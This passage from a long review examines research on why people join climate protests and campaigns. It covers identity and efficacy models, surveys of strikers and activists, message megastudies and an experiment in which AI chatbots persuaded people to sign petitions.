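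One response is to expect less of the model and treat it as what Masson and Fritsche call a "heuristic", a guide to what researchers should look at. Eichinger, Bechtoldt and colleagues (2022) used it this way in *Evaluating the Public Climate School*, to choose what to measure in a pilot study of a German school programme. A guide of this kind can be useful even if it can't be refuted. But then a study that finds a link between, say, norms and recycling supports only that link, not the whole model. *How I See Me*, a meta-analysis of identity and environmental behaviour, describes the model's original support as secondary data, meaning data collected for other purposes.

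Another objection is that including private conduct makes the idea of collective action too broad. If mindset is what counts, researchers need to measure it, because they can't tell from how often people cycle whether they are environmentalists or just saving money on petrol. Supporters of the broad definition reply that groups influence private habits too, and that these habits add up when millions of people share them. That is a good reason to study both, but not to treat them as interchangeable. In the survey by Hrabetz and colleagues, private conduct and demanding collective action correlated at only 0.36, which means they share about 13% of their variation, so evidence about who recycles is a poor guide to who will join a campaign.

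SIMPEA makes the bold claim, which could be proved false, that identification, norms and group efficacy each affect action only if the other two are high enough. Their combined effect would then be more like a product than a sum. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 1. One student identifies strongly with a group that has strong green norms but thinks the group is powerless (0.9, 0.9 and 0.1), and another is moderate on all three (0.5 each). The first student has the higher sum (1.9 against 1.5) but the lower product (0.081 against 0.125), so SIMPEA would predict more action from the second.

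- Averaging the scores gives 0.63 for the first student and 0.50 for the second.
- Multiplying them gives 0.08 for the first and 0.13 for the second.

The first student should be more likely to act if the three factors add together, and the second if they multiply. Studies that find a positive correlation between each factor and action don't show whether the factors add or multiply, because we would expect that correlation either way.

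Masson and Fritsche reported in 2021 that nobody had tested the three-way claim comprehensively. It would be hard to test with a survey, because multiplying the scores also compounds their measurement errors. If each scale has a reliability of 0.8, the reliability of the product is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, so a real effect could easily go undetected. An experiment that varied all three factors separately, with a group for each of the eight combinations of high and low, would be more convincing.

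## What distinguishes people who join climate protests?

SIMCA, EMSICA and SIMPEA all predict that protesters differ from non-protesters in which groups they identify with and what they think those groups can achieve. The school strikes for the climate, which the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg began in 2018, made this easier to test because researchers could compare strikers and non-strikers from the same classrooms.

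### Strikers and their classmates

*Social Identity and Risk Perception Explain Participation in the Swiss Youth Climate Strikes* (Brügger, Gubler and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 4,057 people aged 14 to 25 in German-speaking Switzerland, about 35% of whom had been on a climate strike. Social identity was most strongly associated with having taken part, followed by the belief that youth strikes are effective, then level of education and worry about climate change.

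This was a one-off survey of self-reported behaviour, and the way it recruited strikers probably made identity look more important than it was. Brügger and colleagues recruited mainly through schools, but to get enough strikers they also asked members of strike networks to share the survey in WhatsApp groups. People in a movement's chat groups are likely to identify with it more than strikers who just went along with their class. The survey's efficacy score also mixed action efficacy with group efficacy, because it combined statements about whether strikes work with statements about what young people can achieve together.

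*To strike or not to strike* (Cologna, Hoogendoorn and Brick, 2021) avoided the recruitment problem by surveying students in lectures at two universities in Zurich. Of the 638 students who completed the survey, 30% had been on at least one strike. The table gives the average answers of strikers and non-strikers on scales from 1 to 6. The odds ratios show how the odds of having struck, or of planning to join the next strike, change with each extra point when the other answers stay the same. For a student with a 30% chance of having struck, an odds ratio of 2.06 means one more point raises the chance to about 47%.

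| | Strikers | Non-strikers | Odds ratio, has struck | Odds ratio, plans to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | 5.21 | 4.63 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
| "Humans can reduce climate change and we are going to do so successfully" | 3.18 | 3.04 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Belief that one's own actions will influence others | 4.51 | 3.59 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Belief that the strikes are successful | 4.37 | 3.17 | 2.06 | 2.83 |
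| Enjoyment of protest | 4.18 | 2.87 | 2.33 | 3.30 |

Strikers were hardly more optimistic than other students that humanity would solve climate change, but they had much more faith in the strikes. Cologna and colleagues attribute the first result to their question about humanity and advise other researchers not to use it. People may believe that their movement is effective and still doubt that humanity will solve the problem. As for the second result, students may have joined because they already thought strikes worked, or they may have come to think so after giving up an afternoon to take part.

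The survey did not measure identification, but one of its three questions about enjoying protest was whether students enjoy being part of a movement. Enjoyment, the strongest predictor in the table, may therefore partly reflect identity.

### Activist identity against efficacy

German studies have measured identity and efficacy together. *Fridays for future* (Holste, 2023) surveyed 454 young members of the movement's WhatsApp groups in Germany and found that both social identity and seeing oneself as an activist predicted protest participation. So identity seems to distinguish those who protest even among people who have already joined the movement.

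The most detailed comparison comes from four studies by Uysal and colleagues, with 1,027 participants in total. Studies 1 and 2 were one-off surveys of 325 and 298 people that measured willingness to act rather than behaviour. Study 2 separated non-confrontational action, such as demonstrating or joining an organization, from confrontational action, such as occupying a site, blocking a factory or damaging property. The table gives standardized coefficients estimated with all five predictors included, and asterisks mark statistical significance.

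| Predictor | Study 1, climate action | Study 2, non-confrontational | Study 2, confrontational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist identity | 0.60* | 0.48* | 0.58* |
| Group efficacy | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Participative efficacy | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Expected existential risk from climate change | 0.25* | 0.26* | 0.09 |
| Expected political risk of protesting | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15* |
| Variation explained | 59% | 47% | 44% |

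Activist identity is the strongest predictor in every column, while neither group efficacy nor participative efficacy has a reliable coefficient in any of them. This fits poorly with SIMCA, which treats group efficacy as a motive in its own right, and with the idea that participative efficacy explains why people don't free-ride.

### Why does efficacy fade?

Group efficacy may work through identity, as in EMSICA. In Study 2 it correlated at 0.38 with willingness to take non-confrontational action. About 0.18 of this comes from its overlap with activist identity (0.37 × 0.48), 0.07 is its own coefficient, and the rest comes from its overlap with the other predictors. If confidence in the group leads people to identify as activists, group efficacy's total effect is about 0.25 (0.18 + 0.07). If people are confident because they identify as activists, as in SIMCA, its effect is only 0.07.

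Furlong and Vignoles (2021), in *Social identification in collective climate activism*, surveyed 203 current or potential Extinction Rebellion activists. Their data supported a similar path from participative efficacy to identification with the movement, and from there to both reported action and intentions to act. Group efficacy predicted intentions but not reported action. As with other one-off surveys, causation could run the other way.

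The identity scale may also partly measure past activism. Uysal and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I am glad to be a climate activist". People who have never been active would find it hard to agree. Someone who has already demonstrated ten times will probably say they are willing to demonstrate again, so the scale could predict willingness well without explaining much about why anyone started.

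In *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 1,375 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion's British mailing list. With past participation controlled for, identification with the environmental movement had a coefficient of only 0.08 for lawful action and 0.09 for confrontational action. The coefficients for past participation were 0.24 and 0.29.

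The true importance of identity probably lies between the German and British figures. If identification led people to their earlier protests, controlling for those protests removes part of its effect from the estimate. People on one movement's mailing list may also differ little in how strongly they identify, which would weaken the measured link. The British questions were also about the environmental movement in general, not about being an activist.

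Group efficacy did not reliably predict action in the British survey either, with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.02, even though identification was no longer a strong predictor. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues suggest that hopes of political success no longer motivate British activists, who have had few victories and face increasingly strict protest laws. Other kinds of efficacy predicted action slightly better. The belief that protest strengthens the movement had a coefficient of 0.13 for lawful action, and participative efficacy had the same coefficient for confrontational action. But the final sample included fewer than 1% of the 160,103 subscribers invited, and its median age was 63, so it may not be typical even of Extinction Rebellion.

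A third possible explanation, that young, left-leaning samples vary too little in their beliefs, doesn't seem to be the main one. Participants in the first two German studies did lean left, placing themselves at about 2.8 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). But their answers about group efficacy varied nearly as much as their answers about activist identity, with standard deviations of 0.86 and 0.92 in Study 1. Answers about existential risk varied less than either (0.73) and still predicted willingness to act. Group efficacy might matter more in a sample of the general public, where few people would call themselves activists.

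The wording of the questions may matter more. The German survey asked whether "we" can mitigate the climate crisis without defining "we", so some participants may have had the climate movement in mind, and others Germany or humanity. In the Zurich survey, answers to a question about humanity predicted nothing, while answers to a question about the strikes predicted a great deal. To compare identity with group efficacy fairly, researchers should ask about the same group in both sets of questions.

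### Does expecting catastrophe make people act?

In the German surveys, people who thought climate change was likely to cause extinctions and harm people's lives were more willing to take non-confrontational action. To test whether this expectation makes people more willing to act, Uysal and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments using invented newspaper articles. In Study 3, with 182 participants, some read that climate damage was worse than expected and others read that it would be much milder. In Study 4, with 222 participants, some read that destruction would come within a few years and others read that there was still time.

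Neither article changed readers' views as intended. In Study 3, people who read the alarming version rated the existential risk at 3.93 out of 5, and those who read the reassuring version rated it at 3.87. The attempt in Study 4 also failed. The experiments therefore can't show whether expecting catastrophe makes people act. Uysal and colleagues suggest that Germans are already so concerned that one article cannot shift their views.

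The same articles also described either police violence against climate protesters or a new law protecting them. These passages changed how likely people thought arrest or police violence was, but not their willingness to take either kind of action. This null result is also weak evidence, because the articles changed perceived political risk by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in Study 3 and a third in Study 4. If the coefficient of 0.15 for confrontational action in Study 2 were entirely causal, willingness should have changed by about 0.04 or 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small would take thousands of people in each condition.

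People who expected more trouble with the police were more willing to take confrontational action. Uysal and colleagues propose that people who expect rough treatment whatever they do may choose the tactics they think most effective, or see confrontation as self-defence. A simpler explanation is that respondents had different actions in mind. The survey asked how likely arrest was "if you participate in action against the climate crisis", and someone who pictures blocking a factory will reasonably give a higher answer than someone who pictures a march.

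The British survey has a similar problem. People who had experienced surveillance, arrest, fines or jail were more willing to take confrontational action (0.31). Being arrested may have made them more willing, but people who already block roads are also the most likely to be arrested.

### Concern and efficacy in 12 countries

*System Change, not Climate Change* (Uysal, Vestergren and colleagues, 2024) looked beyond activists, using a survey of 18,746 people in 12 countries in Europe, Asia and the Pacific. The survey recorded whether people belonged to an environmental group and whether, in the past five years, they had signed an environmental petition, given money to an environmental group or joined an environmental protest. On average, people had done about 0.5 of these four things.

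Each extra point on a five-point scale of environmental concern was associated with 0.18 more of these activities, so the most concerned people had done about 0.7 more than the least concerned. Each point of efficacy was associated with another 0.17. The survey measured personal efficacy, with questions such as whether people found it too hard to make much difference to the environment themselves, so we can't tell from its data whether group efficacy or identification would have predicted action better.

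The links depended on political conditions. The coefficient for concern was 0.23 in countries whose governments rarely use force against opponents and 0.13 in those that use it most. Repression made no difference to the coefficient for personal efficacy, but that coefficient was 0.25 in countries with strong environmental policies and 0.10 in those with weak ones. Uysal and colleagues argue that people are more likely to act on their concern when the risk of punishment is low, and on their sense of efficacy when their government seems to be listening.

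The sample includes many people but only twelve countries. On the index of state force, where a higher score means less repression, Russia, the Philippines and Thailand score between 28 and 40, and the other nine countries score between 72 and 82. The comparison is therefore mostly between these two groups of countries, which also differ in wealth and in how many environmental groups people can join or give to. The scores for repression and environmental policy correlate at 0.82, so their effects are hard to separate. The outcome also combines protest with petitions and donations, so it is weak evidence about marches in particular.

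### When researchers record who turns up

All the surveys so far relied on what people said about themselves. In *Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2022) recorded attendance instead. They recruited students in San Diego who accepted that humans cause climate change but had been to at most one environmental event. For six weeks the students received bulletins about Zoom events held by two local climate groups. For another six weeks they also watched two 20-minute videos a week about the climate crisis and the movement, while a member of the research team noted who joined the events.

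Among the 96 students who finished the study, group efficacy had risen by half a standard deviation and personal efficacy by nearly as much. On average, the students rated their intention to engage in climate activism in the next six months at 4.36 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. Castiglione and colleagues had expected about 30% of participants to attend an event, but only two participants did.

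Group efficacy may still affect behaviour. In the pooled 2021 studies, the two correlated at 0.24. If that correlation were entirely causal, a rise in efficacy of half a standard deviation would raise people's tendency to act by about 0.12 standard deviations. If 2% of people would have gone anyway, about 2.7% would then go, which is less than one extra person in 96. There was also no comparison group, so some of the rise in efficacy may have come from participants answering the same questions twice or wanting to please the researchers.

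The study is more informative about the gap between what people say and what they do. In interviews with 40 of the students, 30 blamed the lack of attendance on Zoom fatigue, 25 on the lack of normal socializing and 23 on schoolwork. Only four mentioned doubting that their efforts at an event would make a difference. People may not always know why they stayed away, but a questionnaire about identity and efficacy would have missed most of the reasons they gave.

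Castiglione and colleagues then ran a small pilot in which students watched the videos together and the events took place on campus. This time the students' environmental identity rose by 0.59 standard deviations, but only two of the 38 who finished went to an event. Environmental identity here meant seeing oneself as a "pro-environmentalist", which is different from feeling part of a movement. The students also took part mainly for the $150 payment, and many were short of time and money.

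### Staying and leaving

Activists can also be compared with people who used to be activists. Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave*, interviewed 35 young volunteers from climate organizations in California, 17 of whom had been inactive for at least three months. The table shows some of the reasons for staying and obstacles to staying, and how many volunteers mentioned each.

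| | Still active (18) | No longer active (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason: a sense of community | 94% | 94% |
| Reason: belief that people can make a difference together | 56% | 59% |
| Reason: training from other members | 56% | 12% |
| Obstacle: burnout or overwork | 78% | 53% |
| Obstacle: disagreement with the organization's strategy | 17% | 53% |
| Obstacle: lack of community | 17% | 47% |
| Obstacle: less belief that the movement can make a difference | 6% | 24% |

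Castiglione and colleagues conclude that staying is related to group efficacy, and that people who leave lack a collective identity. The evidence for identity is clearer in these figures. The researchers counted burnout and disagreement over strategy as part of group efficacy, but these are rather different from doubting that the group can succeed. General faith in acting together was about equally common among those who stayed and those who left.

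With 35 people and 61 possible answers, some large gaps will arise by chance, and people who left may misremember their reasons. Still, those who stayed mentioned burnout more often than those who left, so exhaustion alone doesn't seem to separate the two groups. Quarrels over strategy and a lack of friends might help explain the difference.

### People who have never protested

These studies provide much more evidence about who returns to a protest than about who goes to their first. The surveys with the largest coefficients for identity sampled people who might already have been active for years. The San Diego study began with newcomers, but too few of them attended anything to show what distinguished those who did.

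Interviews with four German student activists, in *Psychological Determinants of Collective Action for Climate Justice*, suggest that beginners may have different motives from experienced activists. Only one of the four described a politicized identity when talking about first getting involved, though all of them called their initiative "we" by the time of the interviews. None mentioned participative efficacy as a reason for starting, but they came to feel that their contribution was indispensable. Two had joined because friends or roommates invited them. Four people's memories can't establish a general pattern, but they fit the suspicion that a strong activist identity often results from protesting.

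The traits that lead people to support a movement may also differ from those that lead them to join in. *A question of morals* (Misch, Kristen-Antonow and Paulus, 2021), an online survey of 537 people, found that those who privately care about being moral gave Fridays for Future more passive support, while those who express their morality in ways others can see gave it more active support.

People who have never protested can still be worried about climate change and hopeful. The Zurich students who had stayed away from the strikes rated their worry at 4.63 out of 6 and were about as hopeful about humanity as the strikers. They had less faith in the strikes and expected to enjoy protesting less, but nobody has shown that changing either belief would lead them to protest.

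An invitation from a friend looks more promising, although it is no better tested. In San Diego, 11 of the 40 students interviewed said that not knowing anyone at the events was an obstacle. Being asked may not be enough. In the campus pilot, an activist described upcoming events at every weekly session, and 36 of the 38 students still didn't go.

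## Can campaigns raise group efficacy and identification?

Protesters believe more strongly than non-protesters that their movement can succeed. Campaigners need to know whether they can create this belief in other people and whether doing so leads those people to protest. Experiments can test both, as long as they measure belief, intention and behaviour separately.

### Seventeen messages compared

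The largest test so far is a megastudy, an experiment that compares many treatments on the same outcomes. For *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) invited researchers and practitioners to submit short online messages that might get Americans to campaign on climate change. They chose 16 with the help of an advisory board and added one that had done well in an earlier study. They randomly assigned 31,324 US residents to one of the 17 messages or to a control group that watched a video about tying knots. Each message took about five minutes, and many included a writing task.

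Participants could then act or commit to acting. Public advocacy included signing up for a newsletter and committing to join a march. Political advocacy included signing a petition and writing to a representative, and financial advocacy included donating. For comparison, participants could also commit to flying less and eating less beef. Goldwert and colleagues converted every answer to the same scale and averaged them within each category.

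The most consistently successful message combined efficacy with the emotional rewards of taking part. Participants answered questions such as whether a climate march can help fight climate change, and were then told that the correct answer was yes. They also read about past successes, including how the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, helped advance climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act. Finally, they described a friendship they had made through climate action, or imagined one.

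The table shows how much six of the messages raised each kind of action compared with the control group, in points out of 100. The figures come from the study's supplement, Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*. Asterisks mark differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Message | Public | Political | Financial | Lifestyle |
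|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy and emotional benefits | 9.7* | 6.2* | 5.7* | 5.1* |
| Keeping America's nature pure and sacred | 7.6* | 5.3* | 6.3* | 3.9 |
| What climate change costs households | 6.6* | 5.0* | 4.0* | 6.0* |
| Threat, injustice and efficacy | 6.3* | 4.3* | 4.1* | 0.7 |
| How individual actions lead to wider change | 5.0* | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Americans' shared guilt for past emissions | 1.6 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

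The efficacy message came first for public and political advocacy and second for the other two. Its lead over the message about America's nature could have been due to chance. The message about threat, injustice and efficacy covered two of SIMCA's three motives and did reasonably well, but was no better than several messages with quite different content.

Much of the 9.7-point rise comes from people moving a slider towards "definitely yes", which takes little effort, so it doesn't mean that 9.7% more people will go on a march. Even in the control group, Goldwert and colleagues counted 65% of participants as committing to attend climate marches. By comparison, 2% of registered voters in the Yale and George Mason survey were taking part in a climate campaign.

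Two of the outcomes were real behaviour. Participants could donate money that the researchers had provided, and they could write a letter that the researchers delivered to their representative. The efficacy message raised the average donation from about 4.8 to 5.5 out of a possible 10. A message about exhausted migrating birds raised donations by the same amount, so evidently people didn't have to believe in collective action to donate more. A message about patriotism had the largest effect on letter writing, raising the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%.

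The results may also depend on who finished the survey. About 39% of the control group did not complete the outcome questions, compared with 27% of those who received the efficacy message. If the people who dropped out were less interested in the climate, the two groups were no longer comparable. Under extreme assumptions about the dropouts, Goldwert and Vlasceanu calculated that the effect could range from 1 to 15 points for public advocacy and from −5 to 12 for political advocacy. A less extreme adjustment, based on participants' demographics, barely changed the main results. The gain in public advocacy is therefore fairly secure, and more so than the gain in political advocacy.

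### Why did the efficacy message work?

Goldwert and colleagues call the message's main ingredient "collective efficacy", but much of it concerned action efficacy. It separately covered sharing a video, writing to an official, donating and marching, which were among the actions participants could take a few minutes later. Most of the other messages didn't have this advantage. Someone who has just learned that they were "wrong" to doubt marches may commit to marching partly because the researchers seem to want that answer.

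Goldwert and Vlasceanu recruited 1,986 new participants to find out which part of the message mattered. Some saw only the part about efficacy, some saw only the part about emotional benefits, and others saw both. Both parts together raised willingness to attend a climate march by 7 to 9 points out of 100. Either part alone raised it by about 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

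The evidence that efficacy and good feelings only work together is weak. The combination beat the sum of its parts by 4 or 5 points, and with about 400 people in each condition, a gap of that size could easily be chance. When the question was about moving money out of banks that fund fossil fuels, the effects of the two parts seemed to add up. Efficacy alone had a reliable effect of about 4 points, and both parts together had an effect of 7 or 8.

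In the main study, Goldwert and Vlasceanu estimated how much of the message's effect came from changes in particular beliefs. Greater group efficacy accounted for only about 1 to 1.5 points of the effect on each category of action. Greater personal efficacy accounted for 2.7 points of the rise in public advocacy, more than any other belief or emotion they examined. This fits the experiments by Jugert and colleagues, in which group efficacy influenced intentions only by making people feel more personally capable.

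These estimates are shaky because the survey asked about efficacy *after* people had decided whether to act.

### Believing more and doing less

Until recently, it wasn't clear whether messages could raise efficacy. Hornsey, Chapman and Oelrichs (2021) noted in *Ripple effects* that explicitly telling people their own climate actions make a difference had generally failed to convince them.

Success stories seem to work better, at least for changing beliefs. *Efficacy and Action* (Anspach and Draguljić, 2024) reports two online experiments in the United States that used invented campaign organizations. The first involved 685 people aged 18 to 30 and was about plastic waste. The second involved 852 women and was about school supplies for disadvantaged children. Some participants read about one person who had started a successful movement. Others read a similar story about young people or women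 as a group, or about the organization itself. The control group read nothing.

On a scale from 0 to 12, the story about the group raised group efficacy by 0.5 points among the young people and by 0.8 among the women. But the story about a single person also raised group efficacy, by 0.5 points in both experiments. Anspach and Draguljić suggest that people may have one underlying sense that something can be done, and that it matters less who does it. If so, people don't separate the kinds of efficacy as neatly as researchers do, and a campaign may not need a story about the group to raise group efficacy.

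Participants could then sign a real-looking petition, ask for information about volunteering, or donate part of their one-dollar payment. They learned only afterwards that the organizations didn't exist. In both experiments, people with higher group efficacy were more likely to say they would sign the petition, but not reliably more likely to sign it. Group efficacy predicted only one behaviour, donating, and only among the women.

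Even there, the group story doesn't seem to have raised any money:

- The story raised group efficacy by 0.84 points.
- Each point of group efficacy went with a 2.8-percentage-point higher chance of donating.
- This route therefore added about 0.84 × 2.8 ≈ 2.4 percentage points.
- Among women with equal efficacy, those who had read the story were 6.7 points *less* likely to donate than those who had read nothing.

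The last figure could be due to chance, but similar negative effects appeared among the young people. With efficacy held constant, all three stories reduced their requests for information about volunteering by a statistically significant 8 to 10 points.

Anspach and Draguljić suggest that describing a problem can leave people fatalistic if the message doesn't convince them that anything can be done. Readers may also have decided to free-ride, because each story described a movement that had gone viral and was already succeeding. People in the turnout experiments did much the same when they learned to expect a bigger crowd. A success story could also make the problem seem less urgent. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the control group read nothing. It would help to add a group that reads about the problem but not about any success.

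A campaign could be misled if it tests a message by asking people how effective they now think the group is, because the story about young people succeeded on that measure.

### Efficacy may need hope

Most research on group efficacy concerns situations in which people already think change is possible but may doubt that their group can bring it about. In 2018, Cohen-Chen and van Zomeren asked what happens when people doubt that anything can change. They treated hope as the sense that change is possible, and predicted that group efficacy would motivate people only if they had hope.

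Three experiments tested whether raising group efficacy makes people more willing to take collective action. In the first, on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, where hope is scarce, raising participants' group efficacy did not increase their intentions to act. The other two were about the privatization of Britain's National Health Service and gun control in the United States. People's expectations about these issues were less fixed, so the researchers could try to change both hope and group efficacy. According to Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action*, a summary of the research, greater group efficacy made participants in the gun control experiment more motivated to act, but only if the researchers had also given them hope. The British experiment had the same result.

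High group efficacy with low hope is a slightly odd combination, because a person who thinks change is impossible can't consistently believe that their group will achieve it. They might still think that the group is well organized and would win if anyone could. Perhaps participants without hope took this from the efficacy message, and it would not be surprising if that belief failed to motivate them.

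The results may explain why confidence in the group made no difference to the Israeli activists described earlier. But those activists were still willing to act, so hope may be necessary for efficacy to matter but not for action. All three experiments measured intentions, so it is unclear whether hope makes people more likely to march.

If the finding holds, campaigns waste effort when they advertise their strength to people who think the outcome is already settled. They would do better to start with evidence that the outcome is still open, such as a similar policy that passed elsewhere.

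### Attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour

An earlier megastudy found an even wider gap between changes in people's views and changes in their behaviour. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested how 11 messages affected belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a task that led to tree planting, across 63 countries. None of the messages increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

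Fatigue might be part of the reason. In the later American megastudy, participants did less and less as they went through the list of possible actions. A message that takes several minutes to read may leave people with less patience for a demanding task. If so, the drop in tree planting reflects the online survey format more than the effects of climate campaigns, although a campaign that asks for six things in one email may also tire people.

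Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) quotes Vlasceanu as recommending that people talk about the usefulness of collective action with those who are uncertain about climate change. The American megastudy gives less reason to expect much from such conversations. Its efficacy message was the most effective at promoting public and political advocacy among Democrats, but most of the messages had little effect on Republicans. However, people who are uncertain are not necessarily Republicans, and the two megastudies measured different things.

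*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) compared 17 approaches in 7,624 people. Information about an action's impact made people think it had more impact, but exercises in imagining the future motivated them more. The messages that most change beliefs about efficacy are therefore not necessarily the best at producing action.

#### Eight ways to get a signature

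The clearest evidence on real behaviour comes from a chatbot experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). AI models talked to British adults about petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and protecting trees. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Participants could then sign the real petition on a separate website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

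In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 participants, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to use one of eight strategies. The table shows four of them.

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Choosing freely among all the techniques | 23.7 points |
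| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Moving from shared values to a firm pledge in small steps | 20.6 points |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

Giving facts was the most effective strategy for changing people's attitudes to the petition and the organization behind it, but the least effective for getting signatures. Across all eight strategies, the effects on support for the petition and on signing correlated at only 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a close link is still possible. An earlier experiment with 15 conditions found a correlation of 0.05, which narrows the range somewhat. The factual strategy's opposite rankings are more convincing than either correlation because a similar pattern appeared in both experiments, although in the earlier one facts got about as many signatures as other prompts,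 rather than the fewest.

Two of the other strategies appealed to efficacy and identity, but at the level of the individual rather than the group. One gave evidence that specific individual actions lead to measurable results. The other flattered participants by encouraging them to see themselves as people who turn their values into action. Both increased signing, as all eight strategies did, but neither was among the top three. Because neither strategy appealed to group membership, the experiment leaves open whether a chatbot can make someone feel part of a movement.

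The conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, and changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't. This is encouraging for a cause with many sympathizers and few participants, because sympathizers don't need to change their minds before they can help. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and the participants were paid to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a survey may be getting people to engage at all.

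### Can a message make people identify with a group?

Message experiments provide much less evidence about group identification than about efficacy. The American megastudy asked participants about their efficacy beliefs and emotions afterwards, but not about how strongly they identified with the climate movement. The emotional half of the efficacy message had participants imagine a friendship with fellow activists, which might well have made them feel closer to the movement, but the data can't show whether it did.

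Some of the messages did appeal to a group that participants already belonged to. The patriotism message presented environmental protection as preserving the American way of life. The guilt message also addressed participants as Americans, but told them that the country bears a large share of the responsibility for past emissions. The odds of writing to a representative were 1.27 times the control group's among people who read the patriotism message and 0.86 times among those who read the guilt message. Since 41% of the control group wrote, that means roughly 47% and 37%.

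SIMPEA would predict this, because both messages made people think about being American, but one linked that identity to conservation and the other linked it to pollution. Fritsche gave a similar explanation for why protest posters about humanity's neglect of the planet had no effect. The comparison is exploratory, and the messages differed in many other ways. For example, the patriotic message asked people to write about why conservation is patriotic, while the guilt message tested them on emissions figures. The guilt result is also one of many comparisons and might not remain statistically significant after correcting for them. Still, the contrast between the messages suggests that a campaign could achieve more by changing what an existing identity stands for than by trying to create a new one in five minutes.

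Programmes that bring people together have come closer to changing identification. The more social version of the Berlin packaging programme strengthened ties to the new community. Students in the San Diego pilot came to see themselves as more environmental, which is not quite the same as identifying with a group. But both programmes took weeks and reached few people, whereas a message can reach millions. Ties to a group probably need contact with its members, but no experiment has directly compared meetings with messages.

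### How long do the effects last?

In most of these experiments, researchers measured beliefs, intentions and behaviour in the same session as the message. That is enough to test a message that asks for an immediate signature, donation or letter, but not one that asks people to turn up a month later, because the effect may have faded by then.

Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks and found no difference between the control group and any of the message groups. But only 8,161 people replied, about a quarter of the original sample, and the researchers estimated that the follow-up had between a 6% and a 62% chance of detecting the effects they thought likely to remain. The people who replied were also younger, with an average age of 39, compared with 48 for the full sample.

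The follow-up analysis could also have missed a lasting effect, because its models adjusted for people's answers about action in the first survey, which they completed *after* reading the message. Suppose the efficacy message made someone more willing to march, and they were still just as willing two weeks later. Their first answer would already predict their second, so the model would attribute little or none of the increase to the message. Comparing the groups' second answers without this adjustment would be a fairer test, though it would still need more people.

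Longer programmes haven't solved the problem of getting people who believe in group action to attend events. The San Diego students became more confident in group action over twelve weeks, but hardly any went to an event. Most blamed practical obstacles, which a message about the power of collective action doesn't remove.

Practical help may do more than another attempt to convince people that the group can succeed. Planning when and how to act was among the better strategies in the chatbot experiment, though its advantage was small. Training might also help explain why some of the Californian activists described earlier stayed, although people who stay longer also have more time to be trained. An experiment could test this by offering new volunteers either a talk about the movement's achievements or an afternoon learning to run a stall, then recording who still comes six months later.

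## Can a strong activist identity harm a movement?

In several surveys, people who see themselves as climate activists are by far the most willing to take part in climate action. But a campaign that tries to turn as many supporters as possible into activists could harm its movement. Outsiders may dislike activists and avoid joining them, supporters of one political party may decide that the cause belongs to the other, and committed members may turn to tactics that lose the movement public support.

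### The activist stereotype

In *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) reported five studies of how people see environmentalists and feminists. Negative stereotypes of these activists made participants less willing to associate with them or adopt the behaviour they promoted. Bashir and colleagues concluded that the people who work hardest for change "may inadvertently alienate members of the public". That would be a serious problem for a movement that recruits through personal contact, because its keenest recruiters would put people off.

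Some people who sympathize with a cause say they stay away from its protests because they don't want others to associate them with "protesters" or with the movement's extreme fringe. A campaign that asks newcomers to call themselves activists could therefore lose people who would come to a meeting about flood defences.

Some stereotypes of activists are positive, however. In *My fight or yours*, Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel (2023) studied stereotypes of activists from advantaged and disadvantaged groups. They argue that organizers who recognize the differences between these stereotypes can make use of the positive ones. People also mainly stereotype strangers, so stereotypes may matter less when activists recruit friends and neighbours, who already know them as more than activists.

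People can also dislike activists without turning against their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and the other of 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The more extreme protest gave people a worse view of the activists, but Nylund and colleagues found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

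### When a cause becomes partisan

Dislike of activists could do more damage if it followed party lines. Bliuc, McGarty and colleagues (2015), in *Public division about climate change rooted in conflicting socio-political identities*, argued that American climate "believers" and "sceptics" are two groups in conflict, not just people who know different amounts about the science. Each side had its own identity, beliefs and emotions, which predicted support for action on that side's behalf. If this is right, a movement that makes believers angrier at sceptics may also strengthen the sceptics' identity, though finding two opposed identities does not show that one produced the other.

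Climate Advocacy Lab, a resource site for American campaigners, reports a poll in which 69% of Republicans, 43% of independents and 27% of Democrats said that non-violent but disruptive protests reduced their support for climate action. Even among Democrats, only 21% said that the protests increased their support.

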